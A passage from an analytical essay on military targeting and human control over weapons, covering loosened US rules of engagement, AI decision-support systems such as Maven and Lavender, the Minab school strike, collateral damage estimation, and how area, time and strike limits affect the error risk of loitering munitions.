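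Clear guidance can also get lost as it passes down the chain of command. The US Air Force warns in its targeting doctrine, which Ekelhof quotes, that staff caught up in the daily routine may lose sight of the objectives until their work becomes "blind target servicing". If the relief flights stopped during a truce, the land command might go on launching munitions because radars were still on its list. Each launch could comply with the written rules but serve no purpose. When a munition replaces a crew, there is no one on the mission who might know its purpose and question the attack.

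Outsiders can seldom check a military's rules of engagement. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for American military lawyers, omits important parts of the standing US rules because they are classified as secret. Militaries have good reason for this secrecy, since an enemy who knew the exclusion zones would place radars inside them. But it also means that parliaments and other governments have to take a military's word when it cites its rules of engagement as proof that people control a weapon.

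### American changes in 2025 and 2026

Governments can also loosen the rules by order, as the United States did in February 2025. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met the leaders of US Africa Command in Germany and signed a directive easing limits on air strikes and commando raids outside conventional battlefields. CBS News reported this from unnamed officials, and Hegseth confirmed the story on social media with the word "Correct". The directive gave commanders more freedom to strike without case-by-case approval from Washington, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* (2025). An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) said high-ranking officers could act without White House approval if a target already had an official terrorist designation. CBS News could not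 establish whether the directive covered other regional commands or kept earlier conditions, such as the requirement for two kinds of intelligence.

There is a reasonable case for this kind of delegation. Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist who then worked at the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians, told The Spokesman-Review that strikes had got stuck at "chokepoints" and that senior commanders could respond faster. But commanders who take over decisions from Washington need staff to help make them well, and the administration was cutting that staff. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, which once had around 200 people, was gone. Bryant lost his post and became a critic of the administration. In the same month as the directive, Hegseth also dismissed the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force.

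More than a dozen current and former national security personnel, nearly all anonymous, told ProPublica that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. In Somalia, monitors counted 21 American strikes in 2024 and at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term. Reported deaths, which are not broken down into civilians and fighters, rose much less, from 189 to as many as 359. The increase in strikes is consistent with a lower threshold for approving them, but a decision to fight harder would have produced the same increase.

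Hegseth's speeches are weaker evidence, because a speech does not amend a rule. At Quantico in September 2025, he promised an end to "overbearing rules of engagement", according to the text reproduced by Just Security. On 2 March 2026, days into the war with Iran, he said there would be "no stupid rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch replied in *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) that such rules must always comply with the laws of war, and that his department had already weakened the posts and mechanisms meant to ensure compliance. Without the text of the orders, outsiders cannot tell how much the rules for Iran differed from earlier ones.

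Rules of engagement mostly permit force without requiring it, so a cautious crew can still hold back when a new order loosens them. But if a commander widens the target profile on a stock of loitering munitions, every munition launched with the new setting will apply the wider profile in full, without that restraint.

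## How targets are developed and approved, and what software changes

An approved target set names only a category of target, such as air defences or military fuel. In target development, the second phase of the cycle, staff turn that category into a list of particular objects. This phase takes more time and people than most of the others, and armed forces have adopted artificial intelligence faster here than in any other phase.

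### Five functions and one refinery

Target development has five functions, which Ekelhof says staff cannot easily separate in practice.

| Function | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target system analysis | The commander's guidance, the approved target sets and intelligence of all kinds | Intelligence analysts, with outside experts | An account of how an enemy system works, and candidate targets | Attacking something that makes no difference |
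| Vetting | A candidate target and the intelligence behind it | Intelligence staff | A target with a confirmed function | False or outdated intelligence |
| Validation | A vetted target, the objectives, the law and the rules of engagement | Targeting staff, with legal and political advisers | A target that the force may attack and has reason to attack | Attacking a real military object that the force should leave alone |
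| Nomination | Validated targets from the air, land, maritime and special operations commands | Each command proposes its own | An entry on the joint target list | Proposals that overlap or conflict |
| Prioritisation | The joint target list | The joint commander, with a board's advice | The joint prioritised target list | Spending effort on minor targets, or missing a legal or national objection |

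Ekelhof illustrates the first function with an oil refinery. The same refinery can illustrate the other four in a hypothetical campaign. Suppose NATO wants to stop an armoured offensive, and the North Atlantic Council has approved military fuel supplies as a target set.

Analysts start with the whole fuel system, tracing crude oil from the port to the refinery and diesel from the refinery to the army's depots, to find the point where an attack would hurt the offensive most. If the depots already hold two months of diesel, burning down the refinery won't stop an offensive that will be over in three weeks. Ekelhof adds that a bomb in the wrong place could start a large fire, endanger people nearby and damage the refinery beyond repair, and that the attacker may have to pay for the damage ("you buy what you break"). A non-lethal attack might work better, but planning one takes an expert on refineries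 and an expert on non-lethal methods, and NATO has few of the latter. Suppose the analysts choose the terminal where the refinery loads diesel onto trains for the army.

In vetting, staff check whether the terminal really does this. The photographs of army tank wagons may be eight months old, and the army may have switched to another depot since. Ekelhof gives the example of a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre and leave a week later, after which local people start to return. Staff therefore have to keep vetting a target for as long as it stays on a list. If they get it wrong, forces may attack the wrong building, as American forces did when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

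The terminal can pass vetting and still be a bad target. In validation, staff check whether attacking it would serve the commander's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement allow it, how much harm civilians might suffer, and what would happen if nobody attacked it. If the refinery also heats a city in winter, staff should raise that at this stage. They also check the proposal against other operations, because a special forces team may be hiding beside the railway.

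The air command then nominates the terminal for the joint target list, the master list of known targets under consideration within the approved sets. Placing a target on this list does not authorise an attack. Ekelhof describes three narrower lists that staff derive from it. The restricted target list contains targets that forces may attack only under stated conditions. The no-strike list contains objects they may not attack, such as a hospital next to the refinery. The joint prioritised target list contains the targets the commander has approved, in order of importance.

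A target goes through a joint targeting working group, where staff from several headquarters review it more than once, and then a joint targeting coordination board before it reaches the prioritised list. The board includes the commander, legal, political and technical advisers, national representatives, and representatives of the air, land, maritime and special operations commands. The commander can approve, reject or suspend each target. In the refinery's case, the political adviser might object that nobody knows how much heating fuel the city has stored. The commander would then suspend the terminal as a target, and approve it a week later after intelligence staff found that the city had enough fuel for the winter.

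By this point, people have decided which object to attack and why, and have judged an attack lawful on the facts available that day. They haven't chosen the hour or the weapon, and they don't know who will be on the platform. Validation includes a second look at the intelligence, but an error that survives vetting has a good chance of reaching the final list, as with the school that an analyst mistook for a barracks.

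### Selection before any weapon

Ekelhof's claim that the real selection of targets comes before launch holds for the terminal, because a commander has already chosen it by name when weapon specialists begin detailed work in phase three. The stages overlap slightly more than Ekelhof's argument implies, since the prioritised list already includes a proposed means, lethal or non-lethal, and the command that should carry out the attack.

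The claim is much weaker for the six loitering munitions, because staff could vet only a description of a radar, not the actual radar that ended up in the school yard.

Ekelhof also reports an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. It comes from a single interview, in May 2017, with an intelligence specialist at the Pentagon, who may have overstated the profession's share, and Ekelhof does not vouch for the number. The estimate also covers only the work, not the authority to approve attacks. An analyst may study the fuel system for four months, but the commander approves the attack, perhaps after five minutes' review. Because the commander knows little about the terminal beyond what the analysts have put on the slide, the analysts and any software they use still have a great deal of influence over the decision.

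Targeting staff have strong reasons to use software. A target system analysis can take many months, so staff should ideally begin it in peacetime. But NATO's formal process starts only when the Council decides to act, and studying the weak points of a country is politically awkward when one is not at war with it. Member states can do the analysis themselves and share it, often with strict limits. A Pentagon analyst told Ekelhof that starting after the Council's decision would be far too late in an emergency such as a surprise invasion of the Baltic states.

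Intelligence staff also have more material than they can look at. Ekelhof wrote in 2018 that a single video feed from a drone occupied at least three technicians, and that the armed forces could process only 10 to 15 per cent of what they collected. One person would have needed 24 years of continuous viewing to watch the American drone footage from 2008 alone.

### Filtering, labelling and recommending

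In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) sorts decision-support systems by whether they describe a situation, predict what will happen or prescribe what to do. In target development, software can filter data, label what it finds and recommend targets, and each function removes a different part of the human judgement.

Filtering errors are hard to notice, even though filtering seems the most harmless use of software. A program goes through a month of satellite images of the refinery and shows the analyst the forty that contain trains. If it misses the images that show the army's wagons leaving for good, the analyst won't know there was anything to question. The analyst can check the images the program selected, but finding any it missed requires going back through the raw data, which is the work the program was bought to avoid.

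Labelling can turn an observation into a conclusion. "Tank wagon" describes an object, and an analyst who doubts the label can check it against the picture. Ekelhof mentions other possible labels, including "combatant" and "hostile intent". Those are judgements with legal consequences, and a picture may not contain enough information to test them. If "combatant" appears beside a man on a screen, everyone who handles the file afterwards may treat his status as settled, even though no person has decided it.

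When a system recommends targets, people are left to approve or reject them. They may have good reasons to approve, but Bode warns that automation bias, the tendency to defer to such systems, tends to increase under pressure. Bode cites work by the lawyers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on how such biases can shift decisions towards the machine. On this account, a person at the end of the process may be "ornamental", and a rule that requires one does not address the earlier stages, where people and software prepare the data.

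Lawyers disagree about whether AI decision-support software belongs in the debate on autonomous weapons. Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London gave the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) the example of an attack in which AI identifies the target from intelligence and an ordinary fighter jet bombs it. The attack involves no autonomous weapon, but the software may have made the most important decision. Noam Lubell of the University of Essex also wanted to look at AI across the whole targeting cycle. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, wanted to discuss decision-support software separately from autonomous weapons because a person still selects the target.

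Hinds has the stronger argument on the definition. A commander who approves the terminal as a target on a program's advice has still made that decision and can be asked to explain it. But the distinction protects people only if the commander could realistically have refused, which requires time and a source of information other than the program.

Software can also strengthen human control by giving staff better grounds for a decision. Ekelhof describes one American project to find mobile missile launchers and alert analysts when a launcher moves from a harmless posture to a threatening one, and another to work out where a photograph was taken. Ekelhof thought the next step might be to automate parts of target system analysis, including simulations of how an attack would affect a whole network, but in 2018 knew of no military system that did this.

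### Project Maven

Project Maven, the best-documented American programme, began by filtering and labelling drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. The Pentagon set it up in 2017 as the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. According to Ekelhof, video analysts were then spending 80 per cent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into a spreadsheet.

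American forces were using Maven in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an account written for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Google, the first technology partner, left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and the data company Palantir replaced it. Maven began as a tool for interpreting video. It is now the Maven Smart System, which combines drone, radar and satellite feeds with text on one display and supports decisions about targets.

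*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in a series of exercises. With about 20 people, the corps matched the output of a targeting cell that had employed about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its goal was 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If all 20 people did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. An exercise measures how quickly a staff can work, but it provides little evidence of how many targets the staff would have identified correctly.

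*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they may badly understate how accurate the system is now. They show that the armed forces adopted the software while it was still less accurate than the analysts it was helping. That can be reasonable if the analysts would otherwise never have looked at the footage, and if someone checks the labels before anyone acts on them.

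A 2019 raid in Syria shows how few steps can separate a software label from an attack. While American special forces attacked the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in a strike, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Because Maven detected the vehicle during the raid, the commander decided to strike without the slow work of target development.

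Shabibi also examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found that harm to civilians rose after Maven was introduced, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against confident claims that AI makes targeting more humane. It doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, because the number of strikes that involved the software is still classified, and other parts of the campaign may have changed at the same time.

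### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegations about software that recommends targets concern Israel's war in Gaza. The Gospel, which Israeli forces call Habsora, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day and forces attacked half of them.

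Lavender marks people as suspected militants. For *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. The army had authorised its wide use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that the system was right about a person's links to Hamas in about 90 per cent of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the person was a man.

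If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A 20-second check of a person's sex could catch only a few of these errors, since the system would rarely confuse men with women but might well confuse a fighter with a police officer or with someone who had inherited a fighter's phone. The 90 per cent figure also measures only whether people had links to Hamas, and some links do not make a person a lawful target.

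The officers also said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes that it expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues (2024) reported in the New York Times article *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk.

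The Israeli military denies much of this. It says it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine every target independently and check it against international law. It also says it does not carry out strikes when it expects excessive civilian harm. It acknowledged to the Times that it changed its rules after 7 October. Outsiders can't settle the dispute over Lavender without the records of individual approvals, because the same army could have a written duty to examine each target and a practice of 20-second checks.

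According to the officers, people tested the system, approved it, chose how much checking to require and set the number of civilians they were prepared to kill. The distributed view counts these decisions as human control, and they produced very permissive targeting. But because they set a fixed allowance of civilian deaths for a whole category of people, junior militants, an officer no longer had to ask what killing a particular one would achieve, although proportionality depends on the answer.

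### The 2026 war with Iran

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the number of targets in the war with Iran rose from more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours to 13,000 after a month, an average of more than 400 a day. Maven supported the campaign, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping in late November.

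These figures show that the armed forces can now find and strike targets very quickly. They don't show how many targets were proposed by software, rejected by people, or taken from plans that staff had prepared years before. They also don't show whether the targets were well chosen. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Target system analysis is meant to prevent that mistake by finding the few places where an attack would change what the enemy can do.

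One strike went wrong at this stage. It hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab about an hour after the bombing began on 28 February. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths.

The error developed over about a decade. The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, on land that was once part of the base. Images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. In 2019 an American analyst recorded that the building was a school, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, The Decoder reports. Central Command later created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to the CNN report in KSL's *US strike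 likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes alerts in the platform staff used to develop targets, which warned them that the intelligence was old and told them to verify it again. Sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes for the sake of "expediency" because they were rushing to supply targets at the start of the war.

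If these accounts are right, the failure was in vetting. Analysts had not invented the target, which had once been part of a naval base, but nobody rechecked it. A lawyer who reviewed an attack on a naval base would have had little reason to object. The evidence comes mainly from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. One official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That fits the rest of the evidence, but it also conveniently makes it hard to blame anyone in particular.

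The documented faults behind the strike are an old database, a note in the wrong place and people's decision to ignore a warning. Some reports also blame over-reliance on AI, but the public evidence doesn't establish this. AI may have contributed indirectly, by allowing planning on a scale at which staff could no longer verify every old entry. There were also fewer people to check them. WHYY broadcast a US official's account that cuts had removed two-thirds of the staff who worked on preventing civilian casualties at the Middle East command.

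Minab is good evidence that a debate confined to weapons leaves out much of what can go wrong. People supplied the coordinates, so a rule against letting weapons select targets would have made no difference. Minab also gives some support to the attack-level view, because the fence was visible from above, and a person required to examine a recent image of each site shortly before the attack might well have noticed a school.

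Some targeting experts want to add another software check. The Decoder reports that automatically comparing targets with a public service such as Google Maps could flag a suspected base that the map shows as a school. Larry Lewis, whose work on drone strikes Ekelhof used, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and therefore don't get them. A map comparison would be cheap and might have caught this error, but the commanders reportedly had warnings already. Another warning would have helped only if somebody had been willing to delay the target list while an analyst checked.

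## Choosing the weapon and limiting it before launch

In capabilities analysis, the third phase of the cycle, specialists work out how to attack a target that a commander has approved, such as the refinery's loading terminal, and what the attack might do to people nearby. Planners can match a weapon to the specific place when the target is named, but if the weapon will find its own target, they have to decide in advance what it may treat as a target, and where, for how long and how many times it may strike.

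### Matching the weapon to the target

Weaponeering means calculating which weapons, and how many, would produce the effect a commander wants on a given target. According to Ekelhof, weaponeers ask which aircraft or launcher suits the job, which munition it should carry, whether the force has enough of them, and whether an alternative would work as well. Suppose the aim is to stop the terminal from loading trains for three weeks. Two small bombs on the loading equipment might be enough, while one very large bomb would also wreck the houses across the road.

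Weaponeering means working out what a weapon will do to the target. It is often confused with collateral damage estimation, which covers the weapon's effects on everyone and everything nearby. Analysts were already using software for both when Ekelhof wrote in 2018. The Capability Analysis Tool estimated how effective a weapon would be, and DCiDE helped to estimate collateral damage.

### How American analysts estimate civilian harm

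The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American method for estimating collateral damage in five levels. Analysts first confirm that someone has positively identified the target, and stop if nobody has. They then draw a circle around it, with a radius that depends on the weapon, and look for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can normally end. Otherwise it is "high", and they go to the next level, where they usually consider a more restricted weapon and draw a smaller circle.

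| Level | What analysts examine | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A circle wide enough for almost any conventional American weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | A circle for the precision-guided weapons with the widest effects | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A circle for a particular warhead, fuze and means of delivery | That warhead, or a guided one with a smaller radius |
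| 4 | The effect of blast on nearby buildings, usually with the warhead exploding underground or inside the target | That warhead with the required fuze |
| 5 | The number of civilians the attack may kill or injure, based on population density | A casualty figure at or below the limit in the commander's orders |

In a hypothetical case, a radar stands on a hill above a farmhouse. The Level 1 and Level 2 circles both include the farmhouse. At Level 3 the analysts try a smaller warhead, and its circle stops short of the farmhouse. The estimate is now low, but the aircrew must use that warhead or one with a smaller radius, even if a bigger one would be more likely to destroy the radar. The terminal would need a Level 5 estimate whatever the weapon, because it serves civilians as well as the army. Analysts would count everyone working there as a civilian unless intelligence showed otherwise.

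Analysts can also recommend changes to the attack. A delayed fuze lets a bomb bury itself before it explodes, so the ground absorbs the fragments. A fuze that sets the bomb off in the air protects nearby buildings from blast but puts people outdoors at greater risk from fragments.

People can still be hurt when the estimate is low. At the first three levels, the edge of the circle is where someone unprotected in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. The method assumes that the weapon works as designed. It leaves out secondary explosions, such as a bomb setting off an ammunition store, and civilians whose presence analysts cannot reasonably predict, such as people in passing cars. Analysts are supposed to study daily routines to learn where civilians gather, but a low estimate for a roadside target is weak evidence of who will be on the road.

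The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the estimates "perishable", and if analysts have no images less than 90 days old, they must warn the commander of the added risk. When a target appears at short notice, a forward observer or an aircrew may give a spoken estimate instead, which the Joint Chiefs class as a degraded form of the method.

Misidentifying the target is a more basic problem and, according to a footnote in the instruction, causes most collateral damage incidents. American planners apparently made this mistake at Minab. If planners misidentify a target, their collateral damage estimate may leave out the people inside it.

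The 2015 text is no longer current. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026) refers to a July 2024 edition, so some details may have changed. The course qualifies analysts in five days, with 12 hours of practical exercises.

### Why the estimate does not settle proportionality

The commander still has to weigh the estimate against the military advantage. Four expected civilian casualties might be excessive for one army lorry but not for a bridge that carries most of an offensive's supplies.

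Until 2018, according to Defense Daily, American doctrine set a casualty threshold, called a cut-off value, above which a decision moved up the chain of command. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that cut-off values had made commanders discuss how much civilian harm was acceptable. That is a good reason to have one, as long as commanders don't treat it as an allowance they are free to use up, which is how Israeli officers described the limits in Gaza.

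In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers try to write the comparison as a formula. They divide expected civilian harm by expected military advantage and allow the attack if the result does not exceed a threshold, *p*. Proportionality therefore sets a ceiling, and a separate duty to minimise harm applies below it. A commander who could destroy the bridge with one expected casualty, at no military disadvantage, may not choose a plan expected to cause four.

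The formula shows which judgements a machine would need from people, but it cannot supply them. The law sets no value for *p*, and Kwik and colleagues accept that advantage and harm are both hard to quantify. Their rule for minimising harm selects the plan with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, so it can favour a plan that does more harm. If one plan has a harm of 2 and an advantage of 10, and another has a harm of 6 and an advantage of 40, the rule selects the second because its ratio is lower (0.15 against 0.2), although it triples the harm to civilians. A commander might have good reasons for choosing the second plan, but would need to state them.

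### From one target to a target profile

All these methods start from a known target. If a weapon finds its own targets, planners approve a target profile instead. Article 36 explains in a 2019 paper what can go wrong with these profiles.

The profile has to describe the intended targets in terms a sensor can measure. Some landmines use weight, some torpedoes use sound, and some anti-tank munitions use the shape of a heat source. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes when a weight of more than about 10 kilograms presses on it. Its designers meant it for enemy soldiers, but children and farm animals also weigh more than that. An anti-vehicle mine might require 150 kilograms, which excludes most people but not a farmer's tractor.

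A profile can therefore match things the commander does not want to attack and miss things the commander does want to attack. Narrowing the profile reduces false matches but tends to increase misses. A munition set to detect the heat of any vehicle engine will find most tanks, but it will also find buses. If it is set to detect the exact heat pattern of one type of tank, it may avoid matching buses but miss a tank whose crew has draped a blanket over the engine.

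Some participants in the debate suggest adding a second profile for things the weapon must not strike, such as vehicles with ambulance markings. Article 36 objects that many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and that their markings may not be visible. Such a weapon would also weaken the presumption that a doubtful object is civilian, because it would spare only the civilian objects it recognised. Commanders might use the feature to justify launches they would otherwise have refused. A military could address this last objection by forbidding commanders to count on the feature when they estimate civilian harm.

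When planners don't know where the weapon will strike, they also lose some of the usual ways to reduce harm. They can still choose a small warhead, but they can't shift the aimpoint away from a clinic or use a wall as a shield. The proportionality judgement also becomes harder. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object under attack, so nobody can complete it when activating the weapon. Since proportionality is a test for attacks on military objectives, Sari concludes that it has to wait for verification. The ICRC holds that users must make these assessments before activation. This disagreement is part of a wider argument over whether people can approve a class of targets rather than a particular target.

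One part of the American method could still help. For a moving target, analysts may draw the circles around nearby buildings instead of around the target, and planners could load the same circles into a loitering munition as exclusion zones. Because the analysts count almost every habitable building, the zones would protect the school yard even if the school were missing from the no-strike list. But an enemy crew could protect its radar by parking beside a farmhouse, and the zones would not protect a family driving along an open road.

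### Area, time and number of strikes

Planners can reduce the remaining risk by limiting where and for how long the weapon searches for targets, and how many times it can attack. Governments have also discussed these limits in Geneva. The search area need not match how far the weapon can fly. A munition might travel 100 kilometres to the battlefield but be able to attack only inside a two-kilometre strip.

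A hypothetical example shows how much the limits matter. A munition searches for armoured vehicles in an area where civilians also drive. Let *d* be the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, *A* the area in square kilometres, and *f* the chance that the munition mistakes a given civilian vehicle for a target (the false-match rate). Assume that it assesses each vehicle once and that its errors are independent, so a mistake about one vehicle doesn't change the chance of a mistake about another.

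The area contains *dA* civilian vehicles, so the expected number of wrongful matches is *dAf*. The chance that the munition correctly passes over one civilian vehicle is 1 − *f*, and the chance that it passes over all of them is (1 − *f*)^(*dA*). The chance of at least one wrongful match is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)^(*dA*). With a false-match rate of 1 per cent, the results are:

| Area | Civilian vehicles per sq km | Vehicles assessed | Expected wrongful matches | Chance of at least one |
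|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sq km | 5 | 100 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 2 sq km | 5 | 10 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 2 sq km, after traffic triples | 15 | 30 | 0.3 | about 26% |

The munition is equally accurate in every row. Shrinking the area cuts the chance of a mistake from 63 to about 10 per cent because the munition encounters fewer civilian vehicles. In the last row, traffic triples after launch, perhaps because people are fleeing a nearby town, and the risk rises to about 26 per cent even though the munition stays within its limits. The planner chooses *A*, but can only predict *d* and must learn *f* from tests.

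A time limit works much like a smaller area. If new vehicles replace all those in the two square kilometres every half hour, a munition that searches for two hours will assess 40 vehicles instead of 10, and the chance of a wrongful match will rise from about 10 to 33 per cent. A short search also gives traffic less time to change.

A cap on engagements limits the damage if the profile is wrong. In the larger area, the munition has about one chance in four of making two or more wrongful matches, and with a cap of one strike, only the first can lead to an attack. But if there are no tanks in the area, the chance of one wrongful strike is still 63 per cent. If there are four tanks, and the munition recognises each of them 90 per cent of the time and comes across vehicles in random order, the chance that its only strike hits a civilian vehicle falls to about one in five. A cap is therefore most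 useful when there is good intelligence that real targets are in the area.

The example's assumptions may be too generous. A loitering munition may pass over the same car several times. If six munitions each assess all 10 vehicles in the small area and their errors are independent, there are 60 opportunities for a mistake, and the chance of at least one is 45 per cent. The errors may also not be independent. If the 1 per cent rate comes from one model of van that the software always mistakes for an armoured vehicle, the risk of a mistake depends on how many of those vans are in the town. It would be zero if there were none, and very high if the bus company ran a fleet of them.

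### Why tests may give the wrong error rate

Planners learn about *f* mostly from tests, and it takes many tests to show that *f* is low. A munition would have to assess about 300 civilian vehicles without a false match before testers could be 95 per cent confident that *f* is below 1 per cent. Larger search areas require much lower rates. The six loitering munitions search a square twenty kilometres across, which would contain 2,000 civilian vehicles at the same traffic density. Keeping the chance of a wrongful match to 10 per cent would require a rate of about one in 19,000, and testers would need around 57,000 vehicles assessed without an error to show it. A radar-hunting munition may achieve such a rate, because ordinary cars do not emit signals like those of a military radar, but this would be much harder for a munition that identifies vehicles by their shape.

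Even a large number of tests can mislead if the battlefield looks different from the test site. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) tested software that identifies vehicles in radar images. On one standard dataset, the software named the right type 73 per cent of the time even with the vehicle blanked out, because it had learned to use the surrounding ground. On another dataset, it was right 96.8 per cent of the time in the places where it had been trained but only 22.8 per cent in new ones. Removing the background raised accuracy in the new places only to 30.8 per cent.

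These figures measure how well the software tells vehicle types apart. They don't show how often a weapon would mistake a civilian car for a tank, an error that could be more common or less common. But they give planners a strong reason to doubt that an error rate measured in one landscape will hold when they send a weapon to another.

The categories in a test also matter. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) put cars, buses, trucks and tanks into a single class, "vehicle", which suited its purpose of seeing how models trained on civilian images would perform in military scenes. But a planner could learn nothing about *f* from a high score in such a test, because software that labelled every bus and every tank a "vehicle" would get a perfect score. Article 36 similarly warns against testing a heat-seeking munition only on armoured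 vehicles and then telling commanders that it targets armoured vehicles.

A weapon could be designed to hold its fire when it detects unfamiliar conditions, but a planner would need evidence that its alarm goes off when the software is unreliable. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested one method of flagging unusual radar images. The method flagged most images in one set, although the software classified them accurately, and fewer in another set, where the software made more mistakes. A weapon with this alarm could refuse good targets and attack when it was more likely to be wrong. Other methods may work better.

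### What the planner has to know

A planner can learn from a legal review which uses the state's lawyers considered when they approved the weapon. Kwik and colleagues point out that reviewers judge a weapon for its intended tasks and settings. A munition that cannot reliably distinguish military objects from civilian ones might be approved only for use under water, where there are few civilians, and the planner needs to know that condition.

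The people who set a weapon's limits need training to understand it. In Kwik's account in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, commanders need to understand the weapon and its surroundings to choose a suitable weapon and restrict where and when it operates. They can get these decisions wrong because they don't understand the system, know too little about the area, or trust the software too much. They need to know what besides the intended targets will match the weapon's target profile, though not every sensor value in it. This is hard to predict with machine learning, because an object that triggers a false match may look nothing like a target to a person.

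This knowledge is useful only if the weapon stays the same. Article 36 therefore suggests prohibiting weapons from changing their own target profiles during use. People could still update a profile between missions, as long as they test and approve the new one and explain it to the commander.

### What limits can and cannot control

With reliable hardware and sensible settings, planners can keep a weapon away from a town, stop its search after ten minutes and prevent it from striking more than once. They can also choose a place where few civilians are likely to be. These are decisions about the use of force, and they can prevent more mistakes than a modest improvement in the software. In the example, cutting the area by nine-tenths reduced the expected number of wrongful matches as much as cutting the false-match rate by nine-tenths would have.

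Limits set before launch don't determine which vehicle the munition will strike, and they don't adjust when a road fills with refugees. Planners can allow for such changes, for example by assuming three times the expected traffic, but they have to guess how large a margin to leave. No legal rule specifies whether a 10 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle is acceptable, so someone has to judge that for each operation.

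Tight limits also reduce the weapon's military value. Commanders want a munition that searches for targets mainly because they don't know exactly where the targets are. If they can narrow the search to two square kilometres and ten minutes, they may know enough to send an ordinary weapon against a target a person has picked. They gain the most from autonomy when the search covers a large area and lasts a long time, which is also when what they knew at launch is least likely to remain true.

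## Carrying out the attack and assessing its results

Planners choose a weapon and its limits based on forecasts. In the fifth phase of the cycle, a crew or the weapon itself applies those choices to actual conditions. Ekelhof describes how the force that receives the target repeats the earlier phases in finer detail before launching anything.

### From find to assess

Suppose a drone crew is looking for a mobile missile launcher. The crew *finds* it when a long shape under a tarpaulin appears on camera. The crew and its analysts *fix* it by establishing its exact position and deciding whether the shape is a launcher or a crane. They *track* it by keeping the camera on it as it drives. Someone *targets* it by choosing a weapon, checking the rules of engagement and the expected civilian harm, and clearing the attack. The crew *engages* by firing, then *assesses* what is left, and a commander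 may order a second strike.

Other weapons go through the same steps, but people and machines divide them differently.

| Step | Guided bomb on fixed coordinates | Remotely piloted aircraft | Loitering munition | Air-defence battery in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Analysts, often weeks earlier | Crew, by camera | Munition's sensor | Radar |
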